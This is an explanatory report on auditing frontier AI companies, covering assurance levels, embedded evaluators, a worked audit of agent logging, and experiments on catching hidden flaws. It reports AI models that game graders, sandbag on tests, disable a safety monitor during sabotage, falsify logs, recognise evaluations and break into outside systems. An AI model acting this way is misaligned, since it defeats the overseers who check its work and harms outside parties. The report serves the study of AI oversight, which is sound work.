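"Grey-box" access adds a partial view of how the model reached its answer, such as its written reasoning or the probabilities it gave to possible next words. "White-box" access includes the weights and the network's internal activity as it runs. An auditor with this access can look for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose, or retrain it to see whether a suppressed ability returns. These labels are imprecise, so a contract should list exactly what the auditor will get. For example, Brundage and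 colleagues count written reasoning and probabilities as grey-box in their glossary, but include both under black-box access in their lowest assurance level.

Training data can reveal whether a model was trained on the test questions and whether its training rewarded cheating. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests giving evaluators a random sample of the tasks used in reinforcement learning, because this material is commercially sensitive mainly in bulk. It also recommends testing copies of the model saved during training. Scheming may be visible in a copy saved halfway through training but not in later ones if the model stops writing down that part of its reasoning.

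Documents describe what a company intends to do, and its staff can explain what happens in practice. Board minutes are fairly safe to share, but incident records and interviews can expose weaknesses that an attacker could use. Without those records and interviews, the auditor can judge whether a control is well designed but not whether it works. Researchers have begun to test how much detection improves when auditors have deeper access.

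### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine time, access and methods into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor can detect | What may escape | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
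| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, some documents, key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and obvious gaps in policy | Undisclosed models and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial view of the model's internals, safety cases, log samples, staff from several departments | Negligence, selective reporting of results, and policies that staff ignore | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
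| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, computing records and relevant staff | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that also compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

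At AAL-1, the auditor largely trusts what the company tells it. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself, and might report that it repeated the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. AAL-4 is meant for cases such as a safety agreement between the United States and China, in which each side would assume that the other might cheat.

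The proposal recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 it projected that AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. It said AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. The draft standard for a coding agent would need at least AAL-2, because much of it concerns internal use and an AAL-1 audit covers little beyond a single system.

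### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded assessment is one way to provide this access. Outside evaluators work in the developer's offices, usually on company laptops, with about the same access as employees who do similar work. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, and METR and the research group Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI that summer. The chief executives of both companies have since committed to hosting such assessments. Other industries have long had similar arrangements. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant.

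*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators have to settle.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do the evaluators examine? | Any of the developer's systems and practices | At least monitoring of internal agents, limits on those agents, and model alignment |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with refusals only for a stated reason |
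| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until the work is done, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they assess? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| On what terms? | Rules on access, secrecy, independence and legal protection | Agree all of these beforehand |
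| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the assessment took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, the board, or a government body | The senior employee, then the board, and in time a government body as a last resort |

The three priority areas differ in how ready they are for assessment. Evaluators have already tested monitoring by asking which agents the monitors cover, how often the monitors miss harmful behaviour, and whether anyone acts on the alerts. To assess the limits on agents, evaluators could tell a capable model to try to escape from the isolated environment that staff actually use, but the paper reports no known trial of such an assessment. For alignment, evaluators would test models during training and after release. They would also ask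 the developer's researchers whether current techniques will still work on the models expected in three, six and twelve months. The answers could give early warning of a problem, but as opinions they would be weak evidence of safety.

Each quarterly report would describe the evidence, its limitations and any recommendations the developer has not yet carried out. The developer could remove sensitive details but not findings that merely embarrass it, and the evaluators would state whether the removals affect their conclusions. The developer would then publish its plans and its reasons for rejecting any recommendation.

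People who share an office for months may become reluctant to criticise each other. The paper suggests rotating evaluators if there are enough of them, or having colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings. The evaluators' independence also depends on who pays and licenses them.

### The company's own auditors

Many large companies also have internal auditors, who check how well the rest of the company controls its risks. The head of internal audit reports to the board, not to the managers whose work the auditors examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* explains how an AI developer could set one up. Doing so would help signatories of the EU code meet its requirement to make someone responsible for assuring the board that risk management is adequate.

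Internal auditors rank every possible audit topic by risk and then ask the board to approve a plan. The paper's sample plan allots 100 days to the company's tests for dangerous hacking ability, 100 to the filters that block harmful answers, and 80 to incident response. High-risk areas normally get an audit once a year, but auditors can do a narrower review in six to eight weeks if something urgent comes up between audits. They need to examine technical controls as well as governance. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written procedures before its 2017 data breach, but it had failed to fix a known flaw.

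An audit is internal if the auditors report to the company's own board and management, even if an outside firm employs them. The British bank Monzo, for example, hired an outside firm for all its internal audit work in 2018 and later built up its own team. The board and management can keep an internal audit report private. A frontier AI audit is meant to produce a conclusion for people who have no reason to trust the company, so an internal audit can only supplement it.

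Internal auditors have more time than an outside team, and they remain after it leaves, so they can check whether a remedy still works. Professional standards entitle them to access all the records and staff they need. An outside auditor could repeat a sample of their work and rely on the rest if the results agree.

### Repeating the developer's tests

An auditor who repeats a developer's test can get a different result just by wording the questions differently. *Best Practice* (2026) is the first joint guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. It covers automated tests, in which software marks the answers, often using another language model.

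Under the guidance, evaluators decide in advance why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. For example, "hacking skill" is too vague, so a test can instead measure the share of a set of known flaws that a model exploits without help. Evaluators must score every model the same way, but they may vary the prompts. If the aim is to find the most that each model can do, they should adapt the prompt to the model, because an unsuitable prompt lowers the score for reasons unrelated to ability. They should also record every change.

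People should also mark a representative sample by hand to check the automatic marker. A marker that agrees with them on 95 answers out of 100 may be good enough to compare models that score 40% and 60%. It would be useless for confirming that an agent misbehaves less than once in 1,000 tasks, because the marker's mistakes could far outnumber the real cases.

The guidance excludes tests of agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, and measurements of how likely a model is to misbehave, so it leaves out most of the tests that the draft standard requires. It also does not cover how to interpret results. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will give particular attention to agents in its next work. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for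 more testing of whole systems, because people usually use models through applications.

### One claim, from scoping to public report

Suppose a developer states that "every internal agent run is logged and reviewed" and hires an outside auditor to check the claim at AAL-2. The figures in this example are invented.

**Scoping.** The auditor and the developer first agree on definitions. A run is any session in which a model can use a tool, including one that another agent starts. "Reviewed" means that an AI monitor has read the whole log within seven days and that a person has considered every alert. The audit covers October and excludes training. The auditor writes down what would count as a failure before seeing any data, so that nobody can adjust the criteria to suit the results.

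A sample from the log can't reveal runs that the log omits, so the auditor samples from the records of the servers that run the model, which the company keeps to charge departments for computing. These records list two million runs in October. The auditor picks 600 at random and finds 594 of them in the log. If the sample is representative, the log omits about 20,000 runs (1%), with a 95% upper bound of about 40,000.

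Other agents started all six missing runs. The logging software attaches when an employee opens a session, but sometimes fails to attach when an agent opens one. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes a related gap at Anthropic, where monitoring missed "subagents" (agents started by other agents) until METR discovered the problem.

Only 2,000 of the runs could change the company's live systems, and a random sample of 600 would include fewer than one of these on average. The auditor therefore checks 300 of them separately and finds every one in the log, which gives an upper bound of about 1% on the share of this group missing from the log. The auditor also compares the logs with the network gateway's records, because agents can falsify what they report, as OpenAI's agents learned to do during the Hugging Face incident.

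The server records might also be incomplete, since they cover only 95% of the computing time the company had available. The other 5% may be idle time and maintenance, or it may include runs that appear in neither record. An AAL-2 auditor would state this limitation, while an AAL-3 auditor would have to account for the missing time.

The auditor interviews the employees who handle alerts, with no managers present, and asks each to show how they closed their most recent alert. One explains that alerts build up over the weekend and that the team closes them in batches. The auditor confirms this from the timestamps, which show that on one Monday a single employee closed 400 alerts in an hour, or one every nine seconds.

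**Re-testing.** The auditor then plants 60 runs in which an agent does something forbidden but harmless, such as opening a decoy password file. Labelling these runs would prevent false alarms but also reveal the test, so only one senior employee has the list. The monitor raises an alert for 54 of the 60. An automatic filter discards nine alerts as duplicates, and staff close another nine in batches without reading them. Staff make a proper decision on only 36 violations, although the company's records list all 60 runs as reviewed.

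**Finding and remedy.** The developer sees a draft and can correct factual errors. The developer shows that two of the six missing runs had crashed before the model started, and the auditor removes them from the finding. The finding then has much the same parts as the sample finding in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Finding | About 0.7% of runs left no log, and 24 of 60 planted violations got no proper decision |
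| Severity | High |
| Possible effect | An agent could do damage without leaving a record, or set off an alert that nobody reads |
| Recommendation | Record runs on the servers themselves, stop the filter from closing alerts, and ban batch closing |
| Developer's response | Accepts all three and will hire more reviewers |
| Owner and deadline | Head of infrastructure, 30 days |

The auditor checks 600 new runs that other agents started, because rechecking the original four would show only that the developer had dealt with those four. All 600 are in the log, so the upper bound on the share of such runs missing from it is 0.5%. The auditor also plants 60 new violations, and 57 get a proper decision. With so few trials, the true rate of missed violations could be as high as one in eight.

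**Public report.** The board receives the full report. The public version leaves out the details of how to get past the monitor, and its conclusion might read:

> The claim was not accurate in October. About 0.7% of runs left no log, and many alerts received no real review. After the developer made changes, the auditor found no missing logs in 600 runs of the affected type, and staff properly considered 57 of 60 planted violations. The audit did not cover training, and it relied on server records that account for 95% of the developer's computing. The assurance level is AAL-2. This conclusion lapses if the developer changes its logging software or its monitor.

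*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends publishing enough for readers to understand a result, trust it and use it responsibly. By that test, the sentence about the 95% matters as much as the findings, because it shows readers where unlogged runs could still be.

### Trade secrets, security and delay

Developers worry that auditors will learn how their models work and take that knowledge to a competitor. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes supervised rooms, a ban on taking copies away, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a rival. Certain senior American bank examiners have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. With strict enough rules, evaluators might be less of a risk than employees, who may be able to move to a competitor immediately. Limiting evaluators to the agreed scope also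 protects secrets, but it makes them less likely to notice unexpected problems, and finding such problems is one of the main reasons to have them on site.

Auditors also create a security risk, because their notes may include ways to defeat a monitor. On-site access is safer than remote access, which often requires the developer to expose login details over the internet. Cryptography might eventually reduce the risk further. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its private records without revealing them, but Brundage and colleagues say the method still needs to become much more efficient. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that keeps the model secret from the tester and the test secret from the developer, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

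Delay is harder to avoid. Developers can save time with standard contracts and a dedicated contact person, and evaluators can test a model during training. But major models come out about every 110 days, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, and an AAL-2 audit takes months. Waiting for the audit would delay a release substantially, but without the wait, customers may be using the model before the auditor reports a problem. Delay is less of a problem when auditing a company's internal monitoring and permissions, which auditors can examine without holding up a launch.

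A developer that invites auditors in also takes a legal risk, because a court may order it to hand over their reports. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the incident. As long as audits are voluntary, a careful developer may accumulate more of these reports than a careless one, which may have none. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests ways to limit disclosure but accepts that developers will largely have to bear this risk.

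None of the proposals fully solves the problem of missing information. An employee could carry out a model's weights on a memory stick and leave almost no trace in the computing records. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers and keeping much stricter records of computing use, but they think AAL-4, the only level designed to rule out deliberate deception, is not feasible today.

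## What controlled experiments show about audits

An audit is useful only if the auditor reports honestly, can find what is wrong, and sees the model behave as it would in ordinary use. Researchers have run experiments on all three conditions, although the best one on auditors' honesty took place in Indian factories, not AI companies.

### Paying auditors to tell the truth

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must file an environmental audit every year, and each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but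 a proper audit of a typical textile factory would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

In a two-year trial run with the regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly divided 473 plants into two groups (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

| | Old rules (240 plants) | New rules (233 plants) |
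|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | From the plant, at a price the two agreed | From a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Re-checking | Very little | Independent engineers re-measured 20% of readings on unannounced visits |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well readings matched the re-checks |

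Near the end of the trial, the engineers also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but by the engineers' readings only 41% did. Most of the auditors' figures were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass without looking suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut this by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

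Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. The reduction came mostly from the dirtiest plants, which risked the most from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. A few extreme readings under the old rules account for part of the difference, and capping them reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The new rules also did not stop plants from avoiding audits altogether, since roughly three in ten filed none under either set of rules.

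The trial tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show which mattered most. The accuracy payments may have helped, because reported pollution under the new rules jumped when the payments began. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, re-checks alone would be a weak incentive if a reputation for leniency still won an auditor more work. This counts against AI audit schemes that rely on licensing and rotating auditors but let the developer choose and pay them, because Gujarat's old system had these same features.

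The re-checks are harder to transfer to AI. Two engineers who sample the same chimney within a few days should get similar pollution readings, so the regulator could score each auditor's honesty by comparing them. A second AI auditor could similarly recount the runs missing from a log or repeat an attack on a network gateway. But no instrument measures whether a model is aligned, and two honest auditors might disagree. If their pay depended on agreeing, they would have a reason to use the same conventional tests, even if those tests missed the problem. One alternative is to create a problem on purpose and see whether the auditors find it.

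### Finding a flaw that somebody planted

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective: exploiting errors in the automated graders used in its training. They then asked four teams, who did not know the objective, to investigate the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three teams found it. Those three could examine the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only send it queries. This suggests that deeper access helps, but four teams is a very small sample. Even if access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the least access.

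Anthropic later gave AI agents the same task. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent working alone succeeded in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were again essential. These figures may somewhat overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic had also used the audited model while developing the agents.

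The *AuditBench* experiments complicate the case for giving auditors deeper access to models. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour, succeeding if any was right. With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% without examining the model's internals. It used a second AI model to write many varied passages for the audited model to continue, which sometimes led the audited model to reveal what it had learned in training.

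Tools that read the models' internals helped the agent audit the easiest group of models, but on average made it slightly worse at auditing those with the strongest training against confession. This was partly because the agent used the tools badly. In one case, a tool's output pointed to competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but agents kept asking the model generic questions about puzzles and code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), however, reports that an agent using a rebuilt version of one internals-based tool found 83% to 91% of the planted behaviours in two groups of these models, compared with 35% to 39% using the original version and 42% to 44% using neither. Both groups had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, which makes it easier to find, so the rebuilt tool might work less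 well on the other groups.

Access to internals therefore helps auditors much more when they have good tools and know how to use them. An audit report that lists the auditor's access but not the methods used leaves out a factor that can double the chance of finding a flaw.

Auditors find it harder still when a model sandbags, meaning that it conceals an ability during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest organised by researchers at AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team trained five models, two of which underperformed unless a prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had distracting quirks, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The auditing team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and looking for signs of deception in the models' internal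 activity. It identified one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly classified all three honest models as sandbaggers.

The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They classified two of the five correctly, still slightly worse than chance. Training was more useful for measuring ability. After training on a single correct worked example from the test, both sandbagging models performed at their full ability. Some honest models also improved, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging, but an auditor who only wants to know what a model can do does not need that proof. Under the AI Assurance Levels, it would make sense to let auditors train a copy of the model before measuring dangerous abilities. Taylor and colleagues caution that training may reveal hidden abilities more easily in password-locked models than in models that develop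 sandbagging on their own.

The most encouraging result comes from Anthropic's test of its own audits, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. When one saboteur had to repair a crashing safety monitor, it got the monitor running again by making it detect nothing. An AI agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of the five models. A researcher who normally does these audits had two hours to review the results, and he correctly classified all five models as saboteurs or harmless.

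The agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but this evidence disappeared when it combined thousands of them, many of which showed other, minor misbehaviour. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. Outside auditors should do the same, and they need access to the transcripts because a developer that shares only averages could hide a serious problem without meaning to. However, the experiment shows only that the audit can catch a careless saboteur, because the three had no training in concealment and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic.

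### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training like theirs changes a small part of a model in ways that researchers can often read, whereas a natural flaw may be spread more widely. The models in the sandbagging contest could instead be harder to catch than natural cases, because a team of experts designed them to fool the auditors. If a model came to sandbag without being designed to, its strategy might appear in its written reasoning, where a monitor could see it.

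Models used to test audits sometimes barely show their planted flaws. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 *AuditBench* models. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and much more often than an untrained model did. Only seven passed, so an agent that finds nothing in one of the other six may not have made a mistake. The main *AuditBench* results use a larger base model, and every trained version of it showed its planted behaviour more often than the untrained one.

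Auditors in these experiments also know there may be a planted flaw to look for, and *AuditBench* does not penalize nine wrong guesses. A developer would soon stop listening to a real auditor who made ten accusations to get one right. False alarms matter even more if serious flaws are rare. Suppose one model in 20 has a serious hidden flaw, and an audit catches 90% of flawed models but also flags 20% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, the audit would flag 45 of the 50 flawed ones and 190 of the 950 sound ones. Fewer than one flag in five would be right, so a flag would justify a closer investigation but not an immediate ban. A clean result would be more informative, because it would reduce the chance of a flaw from 5% to under 1%. But that assumes the audit catches 90% of flawed models, which nobody has shown for flaws that arise naturally.

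### Models that recognise tests

Most of these experiments used models that had not been trained to behave better when tested. A real model might do so, and current models can often tell when they are being tested. AISI asked two Claude models, after an interaction, whether it had been an evaluation. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5% (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*). Over the same two versions, the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An auditor who counted only these unprompted mentions would have concluded that the models were getting worse at recognising tests.

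A model that recognises a test when asked may not have been thinking about tests at the time, but there is other evidence that later models do. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity suggested it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. For the later Mythos 5, Anthropic describes the rates as "significant, and not always verbalized". The rate also depends on the test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that frontier models very rarely mentioned being evaluated in its environments, but treats this as a lower bound because models may notice without writing it down.

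Auditors have already lost some results because models recognised the tests. Anthropic did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three sets of extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder, because the model so often recognised them as tests, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, from gentic.news, reports that the outside testing group Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in Opus 4.6 before its release, but saw so many signs of test awareness that it did not think its preliminary tests provided much evidence either way.

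It is much less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In research reviewed by Donnelly and colleagues, one team added or removed thoughts about testing in models' reasoning, which changed how often the models took covert actions. Another team did something similar with openly available models and found at most small effects on their answers. A third altered models' internal activity and found effects that varied in size and direction between models. Auditors therefore have no standard correction to apply, such as doubling the measured rate of misbehaviour. Models are also not always more careful when they believe they are being tested. Mythos 5, for example, attacked real systems while reasoning that the internet was simulated.

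GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how hard such results are to interpret. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company built a test of whether a model given a very difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. This could mean that Astra is better aligned, that it recognised the situation, or both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that its alignment tests can establish less when models are aware of being evaluated. It also reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. The two tests measure different things, but the second is probably a better guide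 to everyday use because its tasks came from real work.

The same document reports that when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on evaluations without being caught. Tests of dangerous abilities could therefore underestimate them. Because OpenAI had asked for this behaviour, the result is evidence that the model can sandbag, but not that it does so unprompted.

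Researchers have tried to detect unspoken recognition of a test by reading a model's internal activity. To check whether this works, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. They then applied three families of detection methods without using any information about what the sign meant, and none could reliably predict when it would appear. The sign is an imperfect guide to what the model believed, however. It appeared on almost every question in one well-known multiple-choice exam, but on only 5% of prompts in a test that uses harmful requests, although the model had mentioned being tested on about 14% of those prompts before this training. The experiment is still discouraging, because exam questions ought to be among the easiest tests for a model to notice, and so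 among the easiest cases for a detector.

Another approach is to make tests more like real use. Anthropic measures how easily its audit transcripts can be told apart from real ones, and has studied whether giving the auditing agent real resources from deployment makes the transcripts more convincing. This will take more work as models get better at spotting small inconsistencies. AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, which strengthens the case for relying on safeguards that an auditor can test without trusting the model, such as the network gateway and stop control in the draft standard.

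### How much scores depend on the tester

Even when a model hides nothing, its score depends on choices the testers make, such as how to count refusals. For some questions that Claude Fable 5 declines, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai, this happened on roughly 8% of tasks in one set of tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, which included the older model's answers in the score. Another firm, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one including the substitute answers and one treating every refusal as a failure. If all tasks count equally, the choice could move a score by up to about eight percentage points. The problem is much worse for dangerous subjects. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, so a low score on them reflects the safeguard rather than the model's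 ability.

Small changes in the prompt can matter just as much. In the section-sign experiment, telling the model that the interaction was an evaluation raised the share of harmful requests on which the sign appeared from 5% to 94%. A tester who tells the model it is being tested may therefore be measuring it in a different state from the one users will encounter.

The result also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. In some of its tests, OpenAI lets an automated attacker try repeatedly to get harmful help, and counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt. Suppose a model resists 99% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. An attacker would have a 1% chance of succeeding with one attempt, about 39% with 50, and more than 99% with 500.

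Testers also make ordinary mistakes. Less than three weeks after publishing its results for Astra, OpenAI corrected the scores on a health test because it had misconfigured the test. It also warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the new ones because its tests and graders change.

A standard with a numerical threshold has to specify how testers will measure the result, or a developer could pass by choosing favourable conditions. It should fix the minimum number of attempts, the computing power and the treatment of refusals, but let an independent tester look for the prompts and tools that produce the model's strongest performance, as an attacker would.

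## What real audits have found and missed

Researchers running an experiment know what an auditor missed because they planted it, but a problem missed in a real audit usually comes to light only when it harms people or somebody repeats the check. The best-documented audits are therefore mostly failures, which makes them poor evidence of how often audits work. But they show things that experiments leave out, such as what the rules required the auditor to examine and whether anyone read the report.

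### Breast implants and an airliner

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) needed a certificate to sell its silicone breast implants in Europe. It chose its own certifier, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which audited PIP's quality system much as certifiers now audit AI companies for ISO/IEC 42001. After winning approval in 1997, PIP switched to an unapproved filler, made partly from silicone that its suppliers had not intended for medical use. *Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) silicone breast implants* (Howe, 2012), a British government review, concludes that even exhaustive testing before approval would not have prevented the fraud, because it began afterwards.

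The French regulator, AFSSAPS, inspected PIP in 2001 and did not return until March 2010, when it discovered the fraud. In between, it relied on TÜV Rheinland for routine checks but never received the firm's annual reports, according to its own *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company*. A patient who later sued claimed that TÜV Rheinland had made eight visits in ten years, all announced in advance, and had never inspected an implant or PIP's business records, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU Court Ruling raises questions regarding Notified Body liability*.

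The patient argued that invoices and delivery notes would have shown that the manufacturer was using the wrong silicone. But the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that the certifier had no general duty to read them, examine implants or make unannounced visits. It had to do more only if it had evidence that the product might not comply. TÜV Rheinland maintains in its *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* that tracking down fraud was not its role. A court in Versailles ruled in its favour in 2021, though other French courts have found it liable.

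AFSSAPS doubts that even a surprise inspection would have exposed such an elaborate fraud. That conclusion suits the regulator, which had made no surprise inspections for nearly nine years. But its own recommendations include a check that might have worked, which is for inspectors to compare the raw materials a company buys with the products it makes and to look at what the materials cost. A company can hide drums of cheap silicone before a visit, but would find it much harder to make years of purchases match years of sales. An AI auditor who compares a developer's logs with its computing records uses the same method.

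In 2007 the British regulator also asked TÜV Rheinland, through its German counterpart, how PIP handled reports of faulty implants. Seven months later it heard that PIP had improved, and it accepted the answer. French officials did not answer a surgeon's repeated letters. In the 21 months after the fraud became public, French authorities received 11 times as many incident reports about PIP as in the previous nine years. Many concerned ruptures from 2008 and 2009, so the small number of earlier reports had been weak evidence that the implants were safe.

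Some of the people who checked the Boeing 737 MAX for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) worked for Boeing. Congress requires the FAA to have a programme that delegates part of its certification work to manufacturers' employees. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, after software pushed their noses down in response to faulty sensor readings. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) blamed both Boeing and the FAA in a report by the staff of its Democratic majority. Boeing employees acting for the FAA had several times failed to alert it to possible safety problems, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). FAA managers had also overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

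Like those Boeing employees, a developer's internal auditors know the product better than an outsider could, but they work for a company with a launch date. The FAA's conduct is a warning about public auditors too, since its managers set aside the conclusions of their own experts. The aircraft had also met the rules, so an auditor who faithfully checked compliance would have passed it. "The problem is it was compliant and not safe," the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said in remarks that Good Morning America reported.

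### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is a closer precedent for AI because it requires audits of software. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to decide whom to hire or promote have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tools.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the "impact ratio" is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so a tool cannot fail the audit.

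Few employers seem to have published audits or notices to candidates. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audits from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined applicant might. Through the search and a follow-up survey, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Most of the employers recruit at one university, so the sample may not represent other kinds of work.

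Nobody can tell from these results whether about 95% of the employers broke the law or fewer did, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement. The city's rules interpret this to mean that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could use identical software and have different obligations. A company that gives the software's score 50% of the weight and an interview 30% needs an audit, but one that gives the score 45% and the interview 55% does not, even though a low score could still lead to a rejection.

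Each employer decides whether its tool is covered, and outsiders cannot see the weights. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that a missing audit may reflect a violation, an exempt tool or no tool at all. Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

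Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad result. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and the published audit would be evidence in it. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, although auditors in the same interviews believed that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would fall below that threshold. The published audits are therefore probably more favourable than audits overall.

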